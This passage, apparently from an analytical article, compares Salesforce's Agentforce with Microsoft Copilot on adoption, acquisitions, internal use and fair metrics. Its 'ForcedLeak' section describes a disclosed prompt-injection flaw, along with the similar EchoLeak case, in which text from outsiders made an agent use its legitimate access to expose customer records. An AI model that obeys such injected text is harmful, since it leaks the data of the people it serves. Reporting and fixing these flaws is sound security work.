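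Another bank, KeyBanc, reached a harsher conclusion in July. Partners and customers told it that companies' data wasn't consistent enough for useful AI work, and that Agentforce wasn't yet good enough. CBINEWS also quotes KeyBanc's comment that Salesforce stood out in its survey of chief information officers "for the wrong reasons". The complaint about data is awkward for Benioff, who had said that Copilot failed because Microsoft lacked the customer's data. Salesforce has that data, but its customers are finding that much of it is inconsistent.

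Buyers had been moderately hopeful. IBM's *State of Salesforce Report 2026–2027* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 59% of Salesforce customers expected the benefits of AI agents at scale to outweigh the effort and cost. This is only an expectation, and IBM earns money by installing Salesforce, but about two in five customers still weren't convinced. The Australian Treasury's staff had been much more optimistic about Copilot, which left more room for disappointment.

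Accounts from individual companies are mixed. Salesforce's favourite early example was the publisher Wiley, which it said resolved over 40% more cases with Agentforce than with its old chatbot. That is a real improvement, but over a fairly weak baseline. The Information reported in December 2025 that the home security company Vivint had instructed its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes failed to do so. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem with fixed triggers, which are conventional software. Salesforce chose the Wiley example, and neither case shows what a typical customer experiences.

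Salesforce's purchases are also evidence of how it rates its own product. In June 2026, it agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Fin makes an agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone, which is Agentforce's main use. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November Salesforce announced the purchase of Cresta, another customer service company, for $2.7 billion. Together, the two companies cost over four times Agentforce's recurring revenue in July.

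Benioff said that Fin would "complement Agentforce", but Salesforce credited Fin with "industry-leading resolution rates" in its announcement, which suggests that Agentforce's rates are lower. Buying competitors is normal in a young market, and Salesforce may mainly have wanted Fin's smaller customers and its engineers. But Salesforce would have had less reason to pay that much for Fin if it were wholly satisfied with Agentforce.

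### Salesforce's own use of agents

Salesforce's most striking case study is its own use of Agentforce. Benioff returned to Bartlett's podcast in late summer 2025 and said he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. If so, he trusts Agentforce with support work that matters to him.

The cut shows what the agents saved Salesforce but not how well they served its customers, who might be waiting longer or giving up more often. The help site is also a favourable setting, because most of its visitors are professionals with questions about software, and Salesforce's extensive documentation already answers many of those questions. Helping airline passengers stranded in a snowstorm would be a harder test.

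Salesforce also reports results from its Manager Agent, which helps its own managers with performance reviews, promotions and coaching. The company says that in a year the agent reached 100% adoption and saved managers 50,000 hours. The adoption figure means little if managers have to do reviews and the agent is part of the process. If 10,000 managers used the agent (an invented number), each would have saved five hours in the year on average, or about six minutes a week. The average licence holder in Microsoft's randomised trial of Copilot saved 1.3 hours a week on email alone.

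Salesforce makes a bigger claim for its sales agents, saying they save teams up to 25 hours a week. That figure is the maximum for a whole team of unstated size.

### ForcedLeak

Benioff complained that Copilot spilled data, but Agentforce has also had a flaw that could have let an outsider obtain customer records from a company that used it. Noma Security disclosed the flaw in September 2025 and called it ForcedLeak. Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak before Noma published the details.

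The two flaws had the same basic cause. An AI product has to read text from strangers, such as an email or an enquiry on a website, and a language model can mistake part of that text for an instruction. Salesforce's permissions and business rules didn't prevent this, because the agent was using access it legitimately had.

Within a year of Benioff's post about spilled data, Salesforce had to fix the kind of weakness he had presented as Microsoft's. One flaw in each product is not enough to rank them, but customer support agents are probably more exposed than Microsoft's product because they are built to read messages from strangers.

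### Which comparisons are fair

Agentforce mostly handles a few kinds of request that a company has chosen in advance, while Copilot helps employees with whatever they are doing. Agentforce's results are therefore easier to count, which can make it look more successful than Copilot even when it isn't more useful.

This rules out several comparisons that either company might like to make:

| Comparison | Why it misleads |
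|---|---|
| 30 million Copilot seats and 9,500 Agentforce deals | A seat covers one employee, while a deal may cover all of a company's customers |
| 26 minutes saved a day and 84% of conversations resolved | One is an employee's estimate of her own time, the other a company's count of closed conversations |
| Copilot's daily users and Agentforce's billions of tasks | One person can set off hundreds of tasks |
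| Copilot's mistakes in the British tests and the CRMArena-Pro scores | The British tests used a finished product with a person in charge, the benchmark bare models working alone |
| Employees who choose ChatGPT over Copilot and companies that buy more Agentforce credits | Employees can choose another assistant, but shoppers can't choose a store's support agent |

Some comparisons between Microsoft and Salesforce hold. Both can show that existing customers are buying more, and both sold far more in 2026 than in 2025. Both also promised a transformation, but some customers' files or records weren't ready for it.

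Slackbot is the fairest match for Copilot, rather than Agentforce, because it also helps employees search, summarise and write, and Benioff himself has compared it with Copilot. Slackbot has passed 2 million monthly users, as Faisal reports, less than a year after its general release. Copilot would have 7.5 million monthly users even if only a quarter of its 30 million seats were in use in a given month. But Copilot is three years old, and it probably had no more than about 1.5 million daily users at the end of its first full year, so Slackbot's start is respectable.

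User numbers can't show which assistant is better, especially when employers choose the software. A company that already pays for both could compare them by randomly assigning half of its staff to Slackbot and the other half to Copilot, then checking after three months which group finishes its work sooner and with fewer mistakes.
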